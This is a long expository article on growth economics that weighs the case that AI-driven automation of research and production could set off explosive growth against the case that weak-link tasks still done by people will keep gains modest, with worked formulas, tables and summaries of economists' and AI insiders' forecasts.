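# Will automation set off explosive growth? The feedback between automation and ideas, and the bottlenecks that slow it

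## Growth, ideas and tasks: the concepts behind the dispute

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to lift growth far above that rate, because automation can help produce new ideas and new ideas make more automation possible. Others expect a much slower change, because they see production as a chain of interdependent steps in which the steps people still perform will limit total output. The two camps share most of their economic theory and disagree mainly about the values of a few quantities in it.

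Explosive growth would end a long record of steady growth in the United States. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, shows that a constant growth rate of 2% a year fits 150 years of US GDP per person (the value of everything the country produces in a year, divided by its population) remarkably well. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150. Income was above this trend in some decades and below it in others, but it kept returning to it. Over the same years, factories and homes adopted electricity, engines replaced horses, and semiconductors, personal computers and the internet arrived. Several of these technologies automated a great deal of work, but none raised the growth rate for long.

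Jones suggests that a big new technology every few decades may be what kept growth at 2%, so AI could be the latest in the series. But 150 years is a short stretch of economic history. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so constant growth is recent. The record justifies caution about forecasts of a break, but it is only weak evidence against one.

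### What growth consists of

An economy can produce more by using more labour and capital, or by getting more out of the labour and capital it has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the second. TFP can't be observed directly, so statisticians subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output and call the remainder TFP growth. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%, which gave combined input growth of 1.7%. That left TFP growth of 0.8%, with the small discrepancy due to rounding.

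To combine the inputs, accountants weight each by its share of income. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software; the labour share is the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, version of 29 March 2026) gives a capital share for US private business of 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. The share hardly moved for half a century, although one would expect it to climb towards 100% as machines take over more work. This stability is a second regularity that a theory of automation has to explain. Economists call the steady growth rate and the steady labour share the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. The rise in the capital share since 2000 casts some doubt on the second.

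Jones splits the 2% annual growth since the 1950s into its sources. TFP contributes 1.3 percentage points, rising education 0.5, and a growing proportion of people in work 0.2. Capital contributes nothing in this accounting because Jones measures it relative to output, and that ratio has not changed. The stock of machines grew because the economy did. TFP is therefore what needs explaining, and its growth in US private business slowed from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% between 2003 and 2022.

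### Ideas, and why they get harder to find

On the standard account, most TFP growth comes from new ideas, broadly defined to include designs, methods, software and vaccines. Unlike other goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at the same time. Jones (2021) illustrates this with computers in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Raising the productivity of a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but a programmer needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the amount of capital per person but on the total number of ideas. Paul Romer worked out this difference in 1990 and received the Nobel Prize in economics for it in 2018.

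Growth can therefore lead to further growth, to some degree. A firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical workforce, without inventing the product again. Doubling labour and capital thus doubles output, and adding ideas as well more than doubles it.

Growth economists describe the arrival of new ideas with an idea production function:

dQ/dt = q · R^λ · Q^φ

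Here Q is the stock of ideas and dQ/dt is the amount added to it per year. R is research effort, which some models measure in researchers and others in money spent. The constant q sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers find less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers chase the same discovery. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, as calculus helped physics, and negative if they make new ideas harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

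Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q · R^λ / Q^(1−φ). If φ equals 1, the denominator drops out and a constant number of researchers keeps ideas growing at a constant rate indefinitely. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, so the same research effort produces slower and slower growth. This decline in percentage growth is what "ideas get harder to find" means. If φ is zero, a constant number of researchers makes the same number of discoveries each year, but the growth rate still falls.

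The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s (Moore's Law), but by the end of that period a doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Jones converts this into a value of about 0.2 for 1−φ. At that value, each doubling raises the effort needed for the next by about 15%, which compounds to roughly 18-fold over twenty-odd doublings. The estimate for the US economy as a whole is much higher. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is about 3 and φ is about −2, so the research needed to keep Q growing at the same rate increases eightfold each time Q doubles. The economy-wide figure is less reliable because it treats measured TFP as the stock of ideas, and Jones concedes that economists have no great measures of ideas.

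If φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas is λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by 1−φ. Under the US estimates, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%. As long as people do the research, effort cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely, because the share of people who work as researchers has to level off. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the historical 2% growth rate to population growth, and another 0.7 to devoting a rising share of resources to research. Neither the gains from that rising share nor those from longer schooling can continue indefinitely, so US growth would eventually fall towards 0.3% a year, or lower if populations shrink. The right benchmark for AI's contribution may then be well below 2%. Machines that do research would change the calculation, since research effort would no longer depend on the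 number of people.

### Tasks, and how well one makes up for another

In these models, a task is one step in producing something, such as tilling the soil or planting the seed. Either people or machines can perform it, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, at $3 each. A machine that rents for $60 an hour and processes fifteen invoices in that time costs $4 per invoice, so the firm keeps the clerk. The task passes from labour to capital if the machine can process more than twenty invoices an hour, or if the clerk's wage rises above $40 an hour. Automation means this switch, which either better machines or higher wages can cause.

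Joseph Zeira built an early model of this kind in 1998. Each task takes a fixed share of spending, so the capital share equals the share of spending that goes to automated tasks. Long-run growth in income per person equals TFP growth divided by one minus the capital share. With TFP growing at 1% a year, income per person grows at 1.5% if the capital share is one third and at 2% if it is one half. Income grows faster than TFP because higher output funds investment in more machines, which raise output again. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that, in this model, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share, but both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

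One way out is to let the share of spending on each task vary. The usual tool is the constant-elasticity formula, here for two equally important tasks:

Y = [½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If the price of one task rises by 1 per cent relative to the other's, firms cut its quantity relative to the other's by σ per cent. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches the square root of the product X₁X₂.

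Let both tasks start at 1, so that output is also 1. Then make task 1 more productive and leave task 2 alone.

| σ | Output if task 1 rises tenfold | Output if task 1 becomes infinite | Task 1's share of spending after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.16 | infinite | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | infinite | 76% |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and the formula becomes 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂). A tenfold rise in task 1 gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. An infinite rise reduces the first term to zero and gives 1 / 0.5, or 2. Going from ten times better to infinitely better therefore adds only a tenth to output. If everyone no longer needed for task 1 moves to task 2 and doubles its amount, the ceiling rises to 4, but output is still limited. At σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling, and perfecting a single task is enough to send output to infinity. Since nobody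 has seen anything like this happen, most models of automation set σ below 1. How far below is contested, and the size of the predicted gains depends heavily on the answer.

### Weak links and the cost disease

When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a neglected one becomes a weak link whose low output limits total output however well the other tasks go. This idea owes much to *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the rubber seals that malfunctioned in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, to explode in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product passes through several tasks, and each worker's skill is the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output depends on all these fractions multiplied together. Ten tasks at 95% each preserve about 60% of the value, and one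 complete failure destroys all of it. Firms cannot make up for low quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of a good one.

Kremer built his model to explain why small differences in skill go with huge differences in income between countries, not to study AI. Growth economists took from it the limit on what any single improvement can achieve. No worker can preserve more than 100% of a product's value, so perfecting one of the ten tasks raises output by only about 5%. A σ below 1 produces a similar limit without capping how productive a task can become. Computers are the obvious modern example. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. It can invert a matrix at once, but its user still has to decide which matrix to invert and is nowhere near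 100 million times as productive.

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in 1967, now called the cost disease. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up more of it. The last column of the table shows this effect at σ = 0.5. Task 1 becomes ten times as plentiful, its price relative to task 2 falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, and its share of spending drops from 50% to 9%. Something similar has happened to computers. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) put the share of US GDP paid to computers at about 3% 25 years ago and 2% now, even though they have spread everywhere.

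The shrinking share matters because an economy's productivity growth is roughly the average of growth across its tasks, weighted by their cost shares. Suppose task 1 improves by 10% a year and task 2 by 0.5%. If spending is split evenly at first, the average is a little over 5%. After about 25 years, task 1's productivity has risen tenfold relative to task 2's, its share of spending has fallen to 9%, and the average is down to 1.4%. The average has fallen even though neither task has slowed, because most spending now goes to the task that barely improves.

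Automation counters the disease by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing forces. Automation increases the number of tasks that machines perform, while falling prices reduce the value of each one. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth holds steady, and the capital share levels off at around one third. This could explain the 2% record, but their variations show that the result depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation, and a somewhat different path makes growth accelerate.

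### Three meanings of "explosion"

Writers on AI use the word "explosion" for very different outcomes. The mildest is a higher level of income. If AI doubled output over twenty years and then added nothing more, growth would run about 3.5 points above trend for those twenty years, then return to its old rate. While the faster growth lasted, it would be hard to tell from a permanent change. A lasting rise to a new constant growth rate would be a bigger change. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

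In the second sense, the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion if the rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Full automation of goods production would have this effect if technology kept improving. Output would then equal the capital stock times its productivity, and growth would equal the rate of technical progress, plus the investment rate times the productivity of capital, minus the depreciation rate. If technology improves by 1% a year, investment is 20% of output, depreciation is 5%, and each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output, growth is 4%. After about seventy years, the productivity of capital has doubled and growth is 12%.

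A Type II explosion is more drastic still, because income becomes infinite at a finite date. It happens when the growth rate rises fast enough as income grows. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and doubles whenever income doubles. Income is then twice its starting level after 25 years, five times after 40 and fifty times after 49, when it is growing at 100% a year. In year 50 it becomes infinite. No real economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so in practice growth would accelerate until something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, stopped it. The early decades would look unremarkable, with growth rising only from 2% to 4% over the first 25 years.

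## The case for an explosion: automation produces ideas that produce more automation

Earlier technologies automated production work, but people still had to invent the next technology. AI could automate the inventing as well. Trammell and Korinek point out that no earlier technology could have automated research and development in full, including the development of better AI. Those who expect explosive growth base their case on this difference, because the number of people would no longer limit research.

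### Once round the loop

The loop begins when AI systems take over research tasks, such as writing code, analysing data or planning experiments, which makes new ideas arrive faster. Some of these ideas improve machines, such as a cheaper chip or a robot gripper that can handle soft fruit. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, firms automate it, as in the invoice example. The people who did it move to tasks that machines can't do yet, and output rises. Part of the extra output pays for more laboratories, chips and machines, so the next round starts with more AI systems doing research and better equipment. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel effect, although they expect it to turn slowly.

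World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* starts from a simpler loop that every economy already has, in which output pays for machines and machines raise output. This loop can't cause an explosion by itself because capital has diminishing returns. A farmer with one tractor gains little from a second if nobody is free to drive it. If AI can also do the driver's work, investment adds labor as well as tractors, and returns need not diminish.

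### People as the limit on research

On the US estimates given earlier, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%. Human populations grow much more slowly than that. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, some of which improved farming again. Michael Kremer modelled this process in another paper of 1993, and Trammell and Korinek note that such a model can explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. This feedback ended when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI workers would restore it, since an economy can build more of them whenever it has more to invest. They concede that economists dispute the data on the distant past, so the history is only tentative evidence for their argument.

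The potential number of virtual researchers is large. Trammell and Korinek adopt an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations per second. If software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That stock of chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but if this one is ten times too low, the chip stock would make up the difference in under three years at that rate of growth.

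Copying also changes the quality of researchers. Each human scientist has to be trained from the beginning, but a developer can train one AI system and run it many times, and can choose the best system to copy. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, find that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Some of the apparent decline in returns to research may therefore come from this fall in ability. When Ekerdt and Wu correct for it, the ratio λ/(1−φ), which measures how fast ideas can grow for a given growth rate of research effort, rises from about 1/3 to 3/5.

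Adding researchers may still not speed up research proportionally. If experiments have to follow one another, a million extra researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. US data can't rule this out, because they reveal only the ratio λ/(1−φ), not λ and φ separately. Trammell and Korinek also consider the possibility that research depends on information from everyday economic activity. In that case, even a vast number of very capable virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply that information.

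### The arithmetic of feedback

A single equation captures the basic logic of the loop:

dX/dt = g · X^Φ

X is the level of technology or income, set to 1 today, and g is today's growth rate. The exponent Φ (capital phi) is the feedback strength. Dividing by X gives a growth rate of g · X^(Φ−1). The growth rate stays at g if Φ equals 1 and rises with X if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, the growth rate fades unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, keeps it steady.

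For Φ above 1, the solution is:

X(t) = [1 − (Φ−1) · g · t]^(−1/(Φ−1))

The bracket shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero at t = 1/((Φ−1) · g), and at that date X becomes infinite. With g at 2%, the formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Φ | Growth reaches 4% | Growth reaches 10% | Growth reaches 30% | X becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 250 | 400 | 467 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 80 | 93 | 100 |
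| 2 | 25 | 40 | 47 | 50 |

An explosion is thus compatible with almost any timetable, and someone can believe in the loop without expecting anything dramatic this century. In every row, growth doesn't double until half the time to the explosion has passed. Φ would also be hard to measure early on. After 25 years, growth would be 2.1% with Φ at 1.1 and 2.7% with Φ at 1.5, a gap that an ordinary boom or recession could hide.

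The equation is a simplification. It treats ideas and machines as one quantity, although machines take time to build and wear out. It keeps Φ constant, although Φ should rise as machines take over more tasks and could fall if land or energy became scarce. It also starts from today's 2% growth rate, which leaves out any sudden jump. If AI doubled the growth rate at the outset, every time to explosion in the table would halve. Most importantly for this dispute, the equation doesn't represent individual tasks, so it can't include weak links.

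### How much automation an explosion needs

Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2019 chapter first appeared as a working paper in October 2017, derive Φ from the automation of tasks. In one of their examples, machines do a share α of the tasks in production and a share β of the tasks in research, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1%. This raises output by η% directly. Part of the extra output goes into more machines, which raise output further, and the total gain comes to η/(1−α)%. Each extra 1% of machines in turn supports β/(1−φ)% more ideas. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies the initial gain by:

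γ = η/(1−α) · β/(1−φ)

If γ is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and income becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen well short of full automation. For example, if η is 1 and α, β and φ are all one half, γ is 2, even though people still do half the tasks.

A φ of one half is optimistic, however. With the US estimate of −2, γ in the same example drops to 1/3 and the loop fades out. Even if machines did all the research, they would also have to do more than two thirds of production for growth to explode. In this model, the machines' share of production, α, equals the capital share, which was 42% in US private business in 2023 according to Jones and Tonetti (version of 29 March 2026). That is well below the threshold, but feedback strengthens quickly above it. If capital grows in line with output, Φ is 1 when machines do two thirds of production, about 1.3 at 70%,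 and 2 at 75%.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach almost the same threshold from the other direction. They assume full automation and ask how much other shortages would have to limit production to prevent an explosion. If doubling everything that investment can provide (machines, chips, AI workers) doubles output, the returns to scale are 1. Given the US estimates for research, growth explodes as long as these returns exceed about 0.68. Land and other inputs that investment can't increase could therefore lower returns considerably without preventing an explosion. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%.

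Trammell and Korinek's review sets out what automating production, research or both would do. The table restates their conditions in the notation used here. Its last column assumes that λ is 1 and φ is −2.

| What machines can do | Condition for an explosion | With US estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology keeps improving | Growth rises without limit |
| All research, while production still needs people | λ > 1−φ | No explosion, as 1 is less than 3 |
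| All research and a share α of production, with σ = 1 | λ/(1−α) > 1−φ | Explosion if α is above two thirds |
| All production and all research | None | Income becomes infinite at a finite date |

Automating production therefore matters more than the debate's focus on automated science suggests. Once machines can build more machines without workers, growth takes off even if research continues at its old pace, as in the Type I example. A fixed supply of land would turn the explosion into fast but steady growth. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and land earns 5% of income. Automation then raises the capital share from 33% to 95% and long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

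Automating research alone does much less in the long run. If population grows by 1% a year, long-run technology growth rises only from about 0.33% to 0.5%. The condition in the second row may hold within chip and software research, where returns diminish more slowly, but spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP. Trammell and Korinek nevertheless expect a burst of progress as capital moves into automated research. That burst might last long enough to produce machines that can take over production as well, which would make the acceleration lasting.

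Aghion and colleagues also supply the main objection. They consider a σ below 1 the natural case, and growth then can't explode until machines do every task. Some obstacles would remain even after full automation. Good ideas may run out, whether people or machines are looking for them. Physical laws also limit certain machines. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly because thermodynamics limits how much of their heat can become electricity. If power is essential, faster computing can't replace it. An AI that rapidly improved its own intelligence would raise output only modestly unless it also found ways to speed up physical work.

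### Growth without new ideas

The argument doesn't depend entirely on research. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology stands still and investment can only add more machines and more AI workers. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a year. In their model, this happens if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output invested. At the chip prices in this calculation, an AI that could replace a worker and ran as efficiently as the brain would cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. On a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the AI would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in roughly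 eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and ignores wear and tear. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, the required investment rate would double from 20% to 40%.

Even incomplete automation could bring a burst of explosive growth. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines become so productive that the tasks they do cost almost nothing, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that people still do. If people keep half the tasks, output rises fourfold, as in the earlier two-task example. If they keep a tenth, it rises a hundredfold, which averages 30% a year or more if it happens within about 17 years. The gain is much smaller under less favourable assumptions. With σ at 1/3 and a quarter of tasks left to people, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their others,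 since nobody knows what f will be and real machines are never free.

They then assess nine objections. Regulation might block the explosion, but they think the rewards for using AI would be too large for governments to jointly restrict it for decades. Land and energy will eventually run short, but they think output could grow about a hundredfold first. That would be enough for an explosion, though growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in less than two decades. They consider each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, along with slow automation and unreliable AI. The combined chance that the obstacles prevent it can still be substantial, though smaller than if they were independent, because more than one of them depends on σ being low. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

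### The forecasts

AI has not visibly raised the growth rate so far. Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, offers a hypothesis in which growth stays steady before an explosion. In this account, AI advances have diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so AI capability and technology grow at the same rate and productivity growth stays stable. But the absolute level of AI capability keeps rising towards a threshold at which AI can innovate without people. Once the economy crosses it, growth either settles at a much higher rate or accelerates indefinitely. If the hypothesis is right, steady growth today is weak evidence against an explosion, but growth figures can't confirm the hypothesis until the economy is near or past the threshold.

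Several people close to AI development expect a much faster economy soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collected some of their forecasts in September 2026 in order to argue against them:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year, in Moll and Imas's paraphrase. Income would double every five to seven years.
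- Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* holds that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". At 30%, income doubles in under three years.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers of an undated social media post to consider "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s".

Moll and Imas read the last of these as growth of 100% a year. The wording could also mean two doublings over the whole decade, which would take only about 15% a year. Amodei's forecast would not count as explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

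Other forecasts come with conditions or later dates. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, warned that full automation of AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, assuming that automation comes earlier than Jones allows.

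All of these forecasts rest on assumptions beyond growth theory itself. Moll and Imas agree that standard theory doesn't limit growth to single digits, and they show that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce a short-term explosion. But they doubt that such a model's assumptions will all hold within 10 to 15 years. They also suspect that AI insiders assume the rest of the economy will change as quickly as their own surroundings, where change is unusually fast.

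### What becomes of the weak links

People who expect an explosion can accept that weak links hold back output today. If the tasks still done by people limit everything else, automating those tasks becomes more and more valuable as fewer of them remain. The 1/f² rule makes this visible. Suppose machines take over another 1% of all tasks, counted from the original total, every year:

| Share of tasks done by people | Rise in output that year |
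|---|---|
| From 100% to 99% | 2% |
| From 50% to 49% | 4% |
| From 10% to 9% | 23% |
| From 2% to 1% | 300% |

Growth would not pass 10% until people did only about a fifth of all tasks, and most of the acceleration would come in the last few years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more generally that under strong complementarity, a steady pace of automation brings slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. On this view, we should expect decades of modest gains before an explosion.

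This argument holds only if machines eventually take over every task. If they instead took over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year, as in the earlier simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth would hold steady (at about 2% for a share of 1%), and people would always have some essential work left to do. Which of these paths automation follows matters more than its initial pace.

Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to expect automation to reach all work. First, if machines that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never improve. Second, although new tasks have often replaced the ones that people lost to machines, people perform every task, old or new, with a finite set of mental and physical abilities. A machine with all of those abilities could do new tasks as soon as they appeared, so inventing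 more work would not make human labor necessary again.

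## The case for slow gains: output waits for the tasks still done by people

Economists who expect slow gains can accept that machines may one day do every task. Their argument is about the decades before then, when machines do many tasks extremely well and people still do the rest. If every task is essential, the tasks left to people are weak links that limit output, and better machines elsewhere add less and less. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetime, but he expects the large gains to arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

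In a conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk, the economist Luis Garicano points out that however many new cancer compounds AI invented, they would still have to go through years of clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. An AI that designed it in an afternoon would cut the total from twelve years to about eight, and designing it even faster would save almost no more time. AI could also help by picking compounds that are less likely to fail, but the trials would take as long as before.

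Jones applies the same reasoning to jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, yet there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster scan reading makes their other work more valuable. Jones thinks automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the wage of the people who do the last quarter. Wages fall when machines take over all of a job's tasks, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers.

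### What infinite productivity would add

In the 29 March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti turn this intuition into a formula for how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The increase depends only on σ and on s, the cost share of those tasks today.

To derive it, write r for (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Let X₁ be the output of the tasks that machines will perfect and X₂ the output of all other tasks. The constant-elasticity formula then becomes:

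Y^(−r) = a · X₁^(−r) + b · X₂^(−r)

Here a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, firms pay for each task according to what it adds to output. The first term's portion of the total is therefore the cost share s, and the second term's portion is 1−s. If X₁ becomes infinite, the first term drops to zero, which leaves Y^(−r) at 1−s times its old value. Solving for output gives:

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

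When s is small, the gain is roughly σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5, the gain roughly equals the cost share, which is why Jones says that infinite software would make us only 2% richer. The table applies the formula to software and to larger groups of tasks.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain at σ = 0.2 | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
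| Half of all human work (one third of costs) | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| Half of all inputs | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 17 of 20 equally costly tasks | 61% | 125% | 567% |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. With their σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in this third of the economy raises output by only 19% (they report 18%), because the other two thirds have not improved and limit total output.

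Jones uses a larger share in the version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in summer 2026. The journal's managing editor reports on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that in this calculation AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. This matches the earlier figure by coincidence, because a share of one half at σ = 0.2 gives the same result as one third at σ = 0.3. The newsletter post *The Compounding Fail* (Thinking Aides) criticises an earlier version of the essay, in which the gain was 50% over a decade. The formula gives the same gain for one third of costs at σ = 0.5.

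The size of the gain therefore depends at least as much on σ as on what AI can do. In his Stanford talk, Jones said that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. A gain of 61% might count as modest for so large an improvement, but at σ = 0.5 output would rise almost sevenfold. Bayesian Investor reports that Jones and Tonetti had moved to σ = 0.2 by mid-2026 and attributes most of the slow growth in their results to that choice. Economists' estimates of σ vary enough to affect the predicted gain.

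The cost share can also be too low. The 2% for software is close to the size of the US software and publishing industry, which excludes programmers who work for banks, retailers and hospitals. Counting them might double or triple the figure, but the gain would still be small. More seriously, the formula holds all other tasks fixed. Free software would presumably help engineers design better robots, which could then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up for a model that includes this feedback, so it estimates the gain from a given set of perfect machines but not how quickly that set will grow.

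Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording find a similar ceiling in a model that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, output and wages in the model level off even if AI grows without limit, because physical work limits them. The podcast also discusses whether "physical" is just a label for whatever machines can't do. If robots can do the physical work, the ceiling rises or disappears.

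### Where the freed workers go

The infinite-productivity formula understates the gains because it leaves people idle once machines perfect the cognitive tasks they used to do. In reality, most of them would look for other work, and the economy would need them in the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti don't add these workers to their example, but the correction is short. The perfected tasks used a share s of all inputs. If those inputs spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much input as before. Output rises by the same factor, on top of the gain already calculated. Multiplying the two adds 1 to the exponent:

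σ/(1−σ) + 1 = 1/(1−σ)

If the automated tasks make up a third of costs and σ = 0.3, the factor is 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78, a gain of 78% compared with 19% under the original formula. The appendix to the March version has the same exponent in a simplified case, where people are equally good at every task and automation moves them onto fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which gives the 1/f² rule from the case for an explosion.

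Even the 78% figure is a simplification, because it assumes the freed workers could do every remaining task. In the cognitive-work example, machines already do half of those tasks. If the freed workers can only join the tasks that other people do, the human work on those tasks doubles, the machines' tasks stay as they were, and output rises by 48%. Over a longer period, however, higher output would also pay for more machines. If the stock of machines grows in line with output, only human work limits the gain. Machines have perfected half of the work people used to do, and all the workers now do the other half, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7.

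| Assumption about the freed workers (σ = 0.3) | Total gain | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| They stay idle | 19% | 0.9 points |
| They join the remaining human tasks, and the stock of machines stays fixed | 48% | 2.0 points |
| Freed inputs spread evenly over all remaining tasks | 78% | 2.9 points |
| They join the remaining human tasks, and machines grow in line with output | 169% | 5.1 points |

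Output still has a ceiling in every row, and none of these results is an explosion. But in the bottom row, growth rises from 2% to about 7% a year for two decades, which few people would call slow. The true result probably lies between the extremes. A laid-off programmer can't become a nurse or an electrician overnight, and may never be as good at the job as those who chose it. Building that many machines would also take decades. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers change tasks and investment build more machines, so the objection applies to their best-known example but not to their simulations.

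Research can also shift to the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in the Jones and Tonetti model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. In practice, inventors would have strong incentives to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But high returns don't guarantee a solution. Elderly care and construction have been expensive for decades, yet their productivity has improved slowly, which is consistent with Baumol's cost disease.

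Coey suggests two further changes to the model. One is to include digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, so that the shortage of human labor would matter less. This would help only with tasks that digital workers can do, so it partly assumes the weak links away. The other is to let machines make people better at the bottleneck tasks. In the current model, either people or machines do a task, and better machines never make a person more productive at it. An AI that lets a nurse spend less time on each patient would be a counterexample, unless one counts the nurse's work as several smaller tasks. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

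### When computing became almost free

Computers are the closest historical precedent for infinite productivity in one kind of task. Computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the half century after 1970, yet economic growth stayed at about 2%. On Conversable Economist, the managing editor asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told about this fall in price. Mass unemployment or an unrecognisable economy would have seemed reasonable guesses.

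Firms' spending on computers is more informative than this coincidence. Jones and Tonetti (version of 29 March 2026) report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Firms bought vastly more computing, yet its share of income ended up lower, as a σ below 1 predicts.

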